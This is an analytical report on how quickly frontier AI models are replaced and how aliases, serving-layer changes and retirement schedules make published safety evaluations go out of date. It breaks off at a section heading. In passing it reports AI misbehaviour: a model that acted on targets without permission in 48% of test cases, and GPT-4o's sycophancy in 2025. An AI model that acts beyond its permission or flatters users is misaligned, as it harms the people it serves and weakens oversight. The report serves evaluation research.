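# Frontier model release cadence and the shelf life of safety evaluations

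## What a safety evaluation refers to and how its result can go out of date

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at its release. Before releasing one, the developer runs safety evaluations, which test whether the model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, or whether its safeguards hold. The developer publishes the results alongside the model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, contains a typical result. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The replies gave no help with the harm 94.67% of the time over the API, the interface through which other firms' software calls the model, and 99.53% of the time on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site.

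Both figures belong to the same model weights, the numbers set during training. Adding a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words, reduced the share of replies that gave some help from 5.33% to 0.47%. That difference of almost five points is larger than any gap between the five Claude models that Anthropic compared in the same test, which were all within two and a half points of one another without a system prompt. Neither figure describes exactly what users met on release day, because Anthropic tested with a near-final version of the claude.ai prompt and left out other safeguards that it runs in production, such as real-time probes and offline monitoring.

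Suppose someone looks up these figures three months later, at the start of December. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 under 9 November 2026, 69 days after 5.1. A user who wants the newest Fable now gets a different model. Another user, whose software is still set to use 5.1, may get the same weights with a system prompt and filters that Anthropic has since revised. A company that runs its own product on the API has written its own system prompt, and Anthropic never evaluated the model with that prompt. How well the September result applies to each of them depends on which parts of the system have changed.

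### From checkpoint to user

During training, the developer saves the model's state from time to time. Each saved state is a checkpoint, and the one that testers examine may not be the one that the developer releases. Developers also keep variants for testing, such as the "helpful-only" version that Anthropic makes without safeguards, which shows what the model could do if nothing held it back. A snapshot is a fixed, usually dated, model version that users can request by its own identifier. (Anthropic uses the word for states saved during training as well.)

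Many users request a model by an alias, a name that the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced the alias deepseek-chat, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The name stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. Users can avoid this by requesting a fixed snapshot, which is called pinning.

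Even with pinning, the serving layer can change. This layer is everything between the user and the weights: system prompts, safety classifiers (separate programs that flag or block dangerous exchanges), the routing that decides which model answers, software and hardware. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that providers assemble this layer when each request arrives and update its parts on their own schedules, often without changing the model name.

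Much of a model's public behavior can depend on the safeguards deployed with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, covers two products with identical weights. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners. Fable 5 went to the general public with extra classifiers, and when these detect a cybersecurity question, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Outside testers who sent such questions to Fable 5 therefore collected answers from two models. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis counted the substitute answers, so its scores blended the two models. Another firm, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. The article also describes a test in which the switch happened mid-task.

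The substitute has also changed. In a later system prompt, Anthropic names Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, as the model that takes over. A blended score from June can therefore go out of date even if Fable 5's weights don't change.

Developers normally run their evaluations before release, on the weights, with little of the serving layer in place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the usual process, in which the company evaluates several checkpoints during training, then bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend that led up to it. Most of the published figures come from the final snapshot, but testers attacked Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards on an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic argued that those results carry over because its safeguards "generally operate equivalently across model snapshots". That is plausible for a classifier that runs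 beside the model, but less so for resistance that comes from the model's own refusals. Abraham and Bucknall found a different mismatch in the card for the older Claude Opus 4.7, where some dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal checkpoints, including ones without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a sensible way to estimate danger, but the result may not describe the released system.

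### From results to a safety case

To conclude that a release is safe, a developer needs a safety case as well as test results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use. Anthropic's reasoning about known chemical and biological weapons in the Opus 5 card is a small example with two steps.

1. Opus 5 is broadly more capable than earlier models that Anthropic already treated as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training. Anthropic therefore assumes that Opus 5 can give such help.
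2. Protections stand between that ability and a catastrophe: real-time classifiers, controls on who may bypass them, a bug bounty, rapid responses to jailbreaks (techniques for getting around safeguards), and security against theft of the weights.

Anthropic concludes that the catastrophic risk is low but not negligible. The two steps of its argument go out of date in different ways. Anthropic already concedes the ability in step 1, so the argument is only slightly weaker if a tester later finds more of it. The conclusion depends almost entirely on step 2, and most of what step 2 relies on is in the serving layer, where an engineer can weaken a classifier without changing the model's weights.

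### Four ways of going out of date

Supersession is the release of a successor to a model. The provider may keep serving the older model, and its evaluation results don't change, but they describe a system that fewer people use. The results keep some value as a baseline. For example, Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* relays Anthropic's claim that the cybersecurity and biology safeguards of Fable 5.2 are as robust as those of 5.1, with fewer unnecessary blocks. Only new tests on 5.2 can support that claim, and their results can be compared with the September figures for 5.1.

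A provider can also change the system under the same name. Behavior drift is a measurable change over time in what a model does under an unchanged name. A silent update is a change that affects behavior but that the provider does not disclose with a named version and a date. By 11 June, within two days of launching Fable 5, Anthropic had changed the safeguard against using the model to develop rival frontier models so that it passed such requests to an Opus model, and had revised the card to match. Anthropic recorded the change in a dated changelog, so this was not a silent update. OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 change to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic.

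Sometimes the system stays the same and the testing improves. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, computing budget and software that testers use to draw out what a model can do. When a model fails a task, it has failed only under the particular elicitation used. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran Opus 5 against small simulated computer networks. It wrote in its summary in Anthropic's card that the model would probably have performed better with more tokens, the units of text a model processes. The score is therefore closer to a lower bound than an upper bound. Tests of safeguards also change. For the September card, Anthropic added seven tasks to its automated attack suite, dropped two that no longer worked and upgraded a grader. It then reran the suite on three older models along with Fable 5.1, which is the only way to compare them fairly.

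A safety evaluation's result can go out of date when the conditions of use change, even if the model and the tests do not. In June Anthropic rated alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, as very low for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But it added that Fable 5's general release opened new pathways to harm. Once anyone can use a model, rival AI developers and governments may rely on it, and a misaligned model could undermine their research or decisions. An assessment that covers use by only a few vetted partners does not account for those pathways.

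It can be hard to tell from published figures whether the system or the measurement has changed. Anthropic gave Fable 5's harmless response rate on claude.ai as 98.51% in July and 99.54% in September, which cuts the share of harmful replies from 1.49% to 0.46%. Anthropic attributes shifts in older models' scores to "routine evaluation updates". But Fable 5's rate over the API was 96.94% both times, and the claude.ai rates for Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did not change either. A revised claude.ai prompt for Fable 5 would fit that pattern better than a general change to the test, though this is an inference that the two tables alone cannot confirm.

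### False, unused or unidentifiable

An evaluation result is strictly a statement about the past. For example, some configuration of Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.67% of a set of prompts before 1 September 2026. If Anthropic measured correctly, that will always be true. But people also use results to claim that a model is safe enough now or that a safeguard still works, and those claims can go out of date.

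An evaluation result can become false when the provider changes the model, so a model that refused a request in June may comply in August. A claim that a model cannot do something was false from the start if better elicitation later overturns it. New evidence about other models can also change an assessment. In July Anthropic rated Opus 5's alignment risk as very low, partly because Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which already had that rating. Within six weeks Anthropic had raised its assessment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It explained the revision in its Risk Reports, which cover all of its models, so the change bears on Opus 5 even if Opus 5 itself did not change.

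Other results are still true, but of a model that nobody uses any more. Repeating the test on that model would be wasted effort, because users need a test of its successor. The old figure can mislead readers if it is quoted under a family name, such as "Claude" or "GPT-5", as though it described the family's current models.

It can also be impossible to tell which system a correct result applies to. Ristea and Mavroudis treat every safety claim as asserting both that some configuration had a given property and that the name a later user types leads to that same configuration. Using their formal definition of a stable reference, they call a claim "unbound" when nobody can establish the second assertion. In one of their examples, reports emerged in late December 2025 that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States responded.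 According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed as the remedy.

Outsiders usually cannot check whether the system a provider serves is the one it tested. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine providers and found none that lets an external party trace an API response back to the evaluation of the snapshot that produced it. This does not show that providers serve something other than what they tested. But if a researcher repeats an old test and gets a different score, the original claim may have been wrong, the researcher's method may differ, or the provider may have changed the system. Without a way to identify the system, the researcher cannot tell whether the two scores describe the same one.

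### Why one expiry date is not enough

Supersession, retirement and behavior drift need to be timed separately. Supersession has a public date, the successor's launch, and we can measure its pace by the release interval, which is the number of days between two successive releases from the same developer unless stated otherwise. Fable 5.1 was the newest Fable for 69 days. We can infer from this how soon attention moved to its successor, but not whether the September results still held on day 68 or stopped holding on day 70.

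A model is retired when users can no longer reach it through a given provider, and deprecation is the advance notice of retirement. The retirement date depends on who hosts the model. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. An old model's safety results still matter as long as any host serves it, even after the developer has released successors.

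Behavior drift follows no set schedule. It can begin two days after launch, as with Fable 5's safeguards, or never become large enough to measure. Unless the provider announces the change, outsiders learn of it only by repeatedly testing the model offered under the same name.

The clocks can also run out in any order, which matters when setting a re-evaluation trigger, a stated change or elapsed time after which a developer must repeat a safety evaluation. Anthropic's change to Fable 5 on 11 June would not have set off a trigger based on the release of a successor or on a fixed period of ninety days. For Fable 5.1, the ninety days would have ended three weeks after Fable 5.2 replaced it.

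## Release records: how soon frontier models are replaced

Fable 5.1 was the newest Fable for 69 days, which was about normal. In the year to mid-November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic replaced the leading models in their main product lines after 42 to 84 days, with a median of about ten weeks. Google was less regular, with one interval of 28 days and another of more than seven months. Many published intervals are much shorter, some as short as four days, because they are measured between releases by any developer.

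### Time at the top of an index

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. Epoch counted the days between the release of each model that set a new high score on the index and the release of the next model that beat it. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. From then up to June 2026, 17 models took the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

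The mean length of the 16 completed leads is also about seven weeks, at 49 days. GPT-5.5 Pro, the last of the 17 models, took the lead on 23 April 2026, 784 days after Claude 3 Opus, the first.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the leading model had changed 17 times. Epoch's count includes changes between models from the same company, and OpenAI often overtook itself. Three of the six longest leads ended when another OpenAI model took the top place: o1 replaced o1-mini, GPT-5 replaced o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5.

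Epoch also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.48 points, although the uncertainty range around each score is about nine points wide. Epoch says several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

Epoch periodically recalculates the whole index, so the list of leaders can change. In June ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. When Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the seven-week finding on 8 July, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again in Epoch's data, at 161.29 to 161.00. Under the June scores, GPT-5.5 Pro's lead would have ended after 47 days and there would have been 18 new leaders. The investor Tunguz (2026) gives a similar average time at the top, 41 days.

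Seven weeks is a fair estimate of how long a model stays the best available. But a company that built its product on Claude Opus 4.6 did not have to switch when OpenAI released a higher-scoring model a month later. To learn when a developer's own users get a new model, we need the intervals between that developer's releases.

### Why pooled gaps mislead

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) puts 67 flagship releases by seven developers, made between 14 March 2023 and 16 July 2026, on a single timeline. The average gap between releases was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a machine-generated report that nobody at the company checked, does the same for ten developers and gives 17.4 days for 2023, 6.6 for 2024 and 4.3 for 2025.

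The gap between releases in 2025 is more than three times as long in Segreto's tally, which has 24 releases, as in Keenable's, which has 84. Keenable divides the number of days in the year by the number of releases, so each additional small model or developer shortens the gap.

Suppose five developers each release a model every 75 days. Together they produce five releases in 75 days, or one every 15 days on average. If five more developers join at the same pace, the pooled gap falls to 7.5 days, although no developer has sped up and each model still lasts 75 days. In general, if developer *i* releases a model every *g*ᵢ days, the average pooled gap *G* is

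*G* = 1 / (1/*g*₁ + 1/*g*₂ + … + 1/*g*ₙ).

Another problem with medians is that they depend on how releases cluster. If the five developers all released on the same day, four gaps out of five would be zero, so the median would be zero while the mean stayed at 15 days. Real launches do cluster. On a chart of 17 July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) marked six new entries from the previous eight days.

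Segreto warns that the pooled stream is "largely a composition effect", meaning that it reflects how many developers are in the count. That explains why the gap is so short, but not most of its fall since 2024. By Segreto's count, OpenAI's average interval fell from 103 days in 2024 to 35 in 2026, and Anthropic's from 116 to 29. Put into the formula, those two developers alone would have gone from a release every 55 days to one every 16, which is 3.4 times as fast, compared with 3.6 times for all seven developers together. New entrants therefore cannot be the main reason for the change, because the two largest contributors released more often. These figures don't show whether they also replaced each model sooner.

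### Intervals within each developer

The table below lists each developer's leading models from late 2025 onward. The dates up to June 2026 come from Epoch's model data. The last column gives the mean interval.

| Product line | Releases | Days between releases | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, leading general model | GPT-5.2 (11 Dec 2025), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar 2026), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | 84, 49, 77, 56, 75 | 68 |
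| OpenAI, with GPT-5.3-Codex | As above, plus GPT-5.3-Codex (5 Feb 2026) | 56, 28, 49, 77, 56, 75 | 57 |
| Anthropic, Opus | Opus 4.5 (24 Nov 2025), 4.6 (5 Feb 2026), 4.7 (16 Apr), 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 Jul), 5.5 (22 Sep) | 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 | 60 |
| Anthropic, Fable | Fable 5 (9 Jun 2026), 5.1 (1 Sep), 5.2 (9 Nov) | 84, 69 | 77 |
| Anthropic, Opus and Fable together | All of the above | 73, 70, 42, 12, 45, 39, 21, 48 | 44 |
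| Google, leading Gemini | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov 2025), 3.1 Pro (19 Feb 2026), 4 Argon (30 Sep), 4 Carbon (28 Oct) | 93, 223, 28 | 115 |

Several of the later dates come from news reports. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates that launch to 3 September, and Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) dates the newest OpenAI models to 17 November. Reuters reported that release on 22 September in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The 9 July date for GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain because 9to5Mac gives only the month. If it is off by a few days, one neighboring interval is longer and the other shorter, but their total is still 133 days.

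Whether to count GPT-5.3-Codex is a judgement call. Its name marks it as a coding model, which is a reason to leave it out of a list of general models. But it scored 155.85 on Epoch's index, compared with 153.75 for GPT-5.2 and 156.22 for GPT-5.4, so it already had most of the improvement between those two general models. Including it splits the 84-day interval between them into 56 and 28 days, and lowers OpenAI's median interval from 75 days to 56.

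Counting cheaper models makes a bigger difference to the interval between releases. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. The gap would have been shorter if OpenAI had not shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. OpenAI's release list also includes GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, all between the two Astra releases. If all of these count, the 75 days split into four intervals averaging about 19 days.

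Those dates matter more than Astra's to anyone who relies on one of the cheaper models. GPT-6 Sol was the newest Sol for seven days, and GPT-6.1 Sol for 49. The names also don't show that Sol changed rank. In July, Sol was OpenAI's strongest model. By September, *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* described it as a faster and cheaper alternative to Astra. A customer who moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol therefore moved to a different tier as well as a newer generation.

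Anthropic's rows show the pooling problem inside a single company. From June it had two lines of leading models, Opus and Fable, which together produced a new release every 38 days on average. But Anthropic took 57 and 60 days to replace the last two superseded Opus models, and 84 and 69 days to replace the Fable ones. The model a given customer used therefore lasted considerably longer than Segreto's 29-day average for Anthropic, which measures how often the company launched something.

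Google released Gemini 4 Carbon 28 days after Gemini 4 Argon, whether one compares the announcements or the general releases. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Argon on 30 September, when only selected cybersecurity defenders could use it. A second post, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), announced its general release on 13 October. Carbon was also restricted at first. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced it on 28 October, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its general release on 10 November. ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Its Latest Powerful And Cybersecurity-Focused AI Model* (2026) reported an interval of two weeks, apparently because it measured from Argon's general release to Carbon's restricted one.

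The 223-day interval before Argon also depends partly on which models count as leading. According to The Blaze's *Normal people want AI that lies less and protects more* (2026), Google missed its June target for Gemini 3.5 Pro and relied on its lighter Flash models instead. One of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out on 19 May and scored 154.89 on Epoch's index, almost level with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 155.07. If it counts as a leading model, the interval splits into two of 89 and 134 days.

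### Are only some developers speeding up?

In June 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick suggested that releases were accelerating at Anthropic and OpenAI but at no other developer. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested this by counting major releases over the previous four quarters. It found six for Anthropic, five for OpenAI, four for Google, two for DeepSeek and none for Meta, and concluded that the pace was rising only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

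SwiftAlerts's count for Meta wrongly omits Muse Spark, a new leading model that Epoch dates to 8 April 2026, about a year after Llama 4 and ten weeks before SwiftAlerts published. Segreto also missed it, writing in July that Meta had gone fifteen months without a frontier language model. SwiftAlerts says it excluded point releases, but its examples include GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Under a stricter rule, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose more releases than the other developers, and the contrast between the two groups would shrink.

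Over a longer period, the two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, sped up. OpenAI released GPT-4o 426 days after GPT-4, o1 218 days later, o3 120 days after that, and GPT-5 after another 113 days. (These are SwiftAlerts' examples of major releases, with Epoch AI's dates, and they skip some intermediate models.) Anthropic's leading models from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet came 112, 124 and 125 days apart, counting an October 2024 revision of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that appears in Epoch AI's later table. Both companies' intervals have since roughly halved.

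The evidence for continued acceleration is weaker. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's release intervals were 98, 28, 84, 49, 77, 56 and 75 days. The first three average 70 days and the last four 64, a difference too small to mean much in such an irregular series. Anthropic's Opus intervals fell to 42 days in spring 2026 and then rose to 57 and 60.

Google's release intervals have neither steadily shortened nor lengthened, and one 28-day interval cannot establish a trend. DeepSeek appears to have slowed, since V3.2 came 63 days after V3.2-Exp and V4-Pro came 144 days after V3.2. Mollick's claim therefore describes the change since 2024 fairly well, but not 2026, when neither of his two leaders clearly replaced its models faster as the year went on.

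How fast a company seems to release models can also depend on how many product lines it has. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, a shorter interval than the one before. Soon afterward, in September, Constellation Research wrote that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' cadence. Anthropic had released two leading models in those 56 days, one in each of its lines.

There are several possible explanations for why the intervals shrank and then leveled off. Mollick suggested that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and SwiftAlerts describes a loop in which engineers use each model to build the next. It concedes that more money, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same chart. Segreto points to a one-time change, in which developers stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship and began to ship them in smaller steps. We would expect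 such a change to make the intervals fall and then plateau. This pattern does not rule out the loop, because developers could also use the extra speed to make each release better.

Counting only large improvements does not settle whether releases are accelerating. In a later post relayed by PulseAugur, Mollick counts only models that scored at least three points above their predecessors on Artificial Analysis's index, and says these releases are accelerating, especially at OpenAI and Anthropic. Tunguz applies the same threshold to the best score from any developer and finds about three and a half months between large steps, with a flat overall release rate. His sample begins only in November 2025, so it contains few large steps and cannot show whether they were rarer before. Keenable's figures for models that took the outright lead on another index suggest a pause in the acceleration. The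 average of the last five gaps between these models fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

### How much the successor differs

The time between releases is a poor guide to how much changed. GPT-5.1 came 98 days after GPT-5 and scored slightly lower on Epoch's index, at 149.84 against 150.00. GPT-5.2 followed 28 days later and scored almost four points higher. At Anthropic, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each arrived about ten weeks after their predecessors, but Opus 4.6 gained 5.9 points and Opus 4.7 gained 0.8.

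Version numbers are no more reliable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls the new models an upgrade and lists faster output and a lower price among the changes. Globaia, which republishes Epoch's scores, lists Fable 5 at 161 in June and Fable 5.2 at 174 in November, a larger increase than that description suggests. Recalculation of the index could account for a few of those 13 points, but probably not most of them.

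General capability scores can also miss differences that matter for safety. GPT-6 Astra made only moderate gains over GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring four points higher on Artificial Analysis's index. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for its predecessor (InfoQ, 2026). OpenAI also gave both models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they acted on targets without permission. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI designed this test itself, and another test of the same tendency could rank the two models differently. But if the result is even roughly right, a safety evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would have been badly misleading about Astra, which was released eight weeks later.

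Safeguards may change along with the model. According to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported large gains for GPT-6.2 Astra in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and added filters for some cybersecurity requests. A tester applying a result from GPT-6 Astra to the newer model would have to account for both its greater ability, which raises the risk, and its stricter filtering, which lowers it.

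Frontier models can improve substantially in just 28 days. ETV Bharat reports Google's claims that Gemini 4 Carbon makes about half as many unsupported statements as Argon and set records on tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If Google is right, a cybersecurity evaluation of Argon completed on the day of its general release would have understated what Google's best public model could do four weeks later.

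## Provider documents: pinning, retirement and the link between evaluations and served models

OpenAI and Anthropic usually replace a leading model after about ten weeks, but they keep the old one in service for much longer. Claude Opus 4.5 was the newest Opus for 73 days. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives its retirement date as 22 January 2027, 424 days after its release. In the 351 days between its replacement and its retirement, anyone with an API account can rerun an old evaluation of Opus 4.5.

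Such a rerun is informative only if the model name still refers to the model Anthropic tested and the tester can confirm this. Providers publish a lot about how long a model will be available, less about what its name refers to, and almost nothing that would let an outsider check this.

### From release to retirement

The table shows how long several models were, or still are, available under their own names. For Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the OpenAI models, the count starts from the date in the model's identifier. The Google dates come from Google's *Gemini deprecations* and its API changelog, except for the notice about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which comes from a copy in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

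| Model | Release | End of access under that name | Days' notice | Days from release to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 61 | 365 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 61 | 427 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 22 Jan 2027 | 60 | 424 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 snapshot | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 | 891 |
| OpenAI o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 183 | 604 |
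| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 183 | 491 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 103 | 481 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 29 | 532 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 9 Mar 2026 | 11 | 111 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 0 | 56 |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and it gave 60 to 62 days for every retirement it announced in 2026. Earlier notice periods were longer, such as the 189 days for Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic also publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model, one year after its release. On that schedule, a tester can repeat the September API test of Claude Fable 5.1 until at least 1 September 2027.

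OpenAI promises six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialized variants such as its coding models, and as little as two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, but on 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down the August and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, three months later. It set the same date for GPT-4.1. OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter notice, and neither model resembles the specialized variants it lists as examples.

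After that date, published GPT-4o scores remain as records, but outsiders can no longer repeat the measurements. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but running the old test on Luna would evaluate a different model. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own data, shut down along with the original model, so a researcher who had retrained GPT-4o to see how easily its safeguards can be removed would lose that version too. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for continued access "in some cases", which is more likely to suit a large company than a university group. Even before January, researchers cannot use the two snapshots to test how the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 behaved, because both date from 2024.

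Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones and acknowledges that researchers then lose access to them for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving model weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point". OpenAI makes no comparable commitment on its deprecation page.

Because the weights are preserved, Anthropic could rerun old evaluations, or let an outside institute do so, if a later incident cast doubt on a safety case from 2026. Independent researchers could not rerun them without Anthropic's help. The weights alone would be enough only to test the bare model. To reproduce the 99.53% that Fable 5.1 scored with the claude.ai system prompt, Anthropic would also need that prompt. To repeat a test of the safeguards, it would need the classifiers used at the time and software that could still run them.

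### What a pinned name fixes

A dated identifier such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 is meant to reach the same snapshot next month as it does today, but an undated identifier can also be pinned. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Anthropic has used undated identifiers for fixed snapshots since its Claude 4.6 generation, so claude-opus-4-7 is a pinned name. OpenAI's gpt-5, also undated, is an alias.

Specifying a version number does not guarantee that requests reach that version either. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a generally available model on 13 August 2026, and its successor, 3.8 Flash, 20 days later. On 8 October, Google announced in its changelog that it was automatically routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It made a similar switch from 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash the same day. The changelog contains no earlier warning of either switch.

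This differs from Google's deprecation page in June, which defined a shut-down model as one that Google had turned off completely, with no endpoint left to call. Google Cloud's *model versions* likewise states that a request for a retired model typically returns an error. Anthropic also returns an error for requests to its retired models.

For an evaluator, an error is better than rerouting. Suppose a researcher runs the same safety test every week with gemini-3.7-flash in the settings file. An error would have stopped the series on 8 October. With rerouting, the test keeps producing scores, but those after 8 October come from another model and are recorded under the old name. A jump in the refusal rate would look like behavior drift in 3.7 Flash. Google disclosed the switch, so it was not a silent update, but the researcher has to read the changelog to learn of it.

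Gemini 2.5 Pro shows two other ways researchers can lose access to an old model. On 18 September Google limited the 2.5 models to users who had "actively used them in the past", while stressing that it had not deprecated them. A developer complained on Google's forum, in *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, that a new project got an error although Google still listed a shutdown date of 16 October. A research group that had never used 2.5 Pro therefore could not check somebody else's published result, even while the model was still available to existing users. In November, according to Releasebot, Google announced that from 1 December it would send requests for 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash, a model from its lighter line, although in June it had recommended Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the replacement.

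Providers can also remove settings that a test depends on. Many evaluators set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero so that repeated runs differ less. Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature on Claude 4.7 and later models, and removed the setting from the API version of 21 October 2026. Google deprecated the setting in July. A tester who keeps an older version of Anthropic's API can still repeat a zero-temperature test on Opus 4.6, but cannot run the same test on its successors. As Abraham and Bucknall note, a zero temperature only reduces variation within one snapshot. It does not ensure that the provider is still serving that snapshot.

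Nor does a pinned name fix the serving layer. Ristea and Mavroudis found that OpenAI's own configuration label kept changing even under dated names.

### How an alias moves

The provider moves every user of an alias to a new model by editing one entry in the table that matches names to snapshots. Users don't have to change anything, and they won't notice the switch unless they read the release notes.

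The name deepseek-chat pointed to ten documented releases over the nineteen months from May 2024, or about one every two months. OpenAI and Anthropic replace their leading models at a similar pace, but their customers can pin a snapshot and stay on it until it is retired, while deepseek-chat users move to the new model on the day of the switch. Someone who measured how often deepseek-chat refused harmful requests in May 2024 and again at the end of 2025 would have tested the first and last of the ten releases.

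According to Abraham and Bucknall, DeepSeek upgraded both deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder to DeepSeek V2.5 but kept the two aliases for backward compatibility. Anyone who compared the "chat" and "coder" models after that would have been comparing V2.5 with itself.

DeepSeek recorded these changes in its public release notes, so researchers who logged the date of each test can work out which release they tested. That is harder with OpenAI's chat-latest, an alias that follows the model paying ChatGPT users get. OpenAI's *Changelog* says the company again moved the alias to a new snapshot on 24 November 2026 and will keep updating it regularly, but the entry does not identify the snapshot. OpenAI recommends other models for production use, but the alias is the closest an API user can come to testing what ChatGPT's users see.

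### The same model on another host

Cloud hosts set their own retirement dates. On Amazon Bedrock, a model enters a "Legacy" state before its end of life. This notice period is usually six months and otherwise 45 days. Only models launched on or after 7 September 2026 can have the 45-day period, according to *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a post on the personal blog Barking Iguana. Some models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, follow the developer's terms instead.

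A host can therefore keep an old evaluation repeatable after the developer has withdrawn the model. The developer Cohere retired one of its Command R models from its own API on 15 September 2025, and Bedrock served it for another 338 days. But according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, new customers cannot use Legacy models, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days of inactivity. An auditor who repeats a test once a month could lose access to the model between runs.

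Retirement dates can differ even within one company. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user of Google's forum reported that the developer API listed no shutdown date for that model, while the enterprise cloud service listed 20 October 2026.

A host may also serve a different system under the same name. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI discloses that it serves the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, a compressed number format, but Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the format. Lower precision can change a model's answers. A refusal rate measured on Azure may partly reflect Microsoft's filter, and one measured on Together AI may not hold on Groq.

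### The Silent Updates Scorecard

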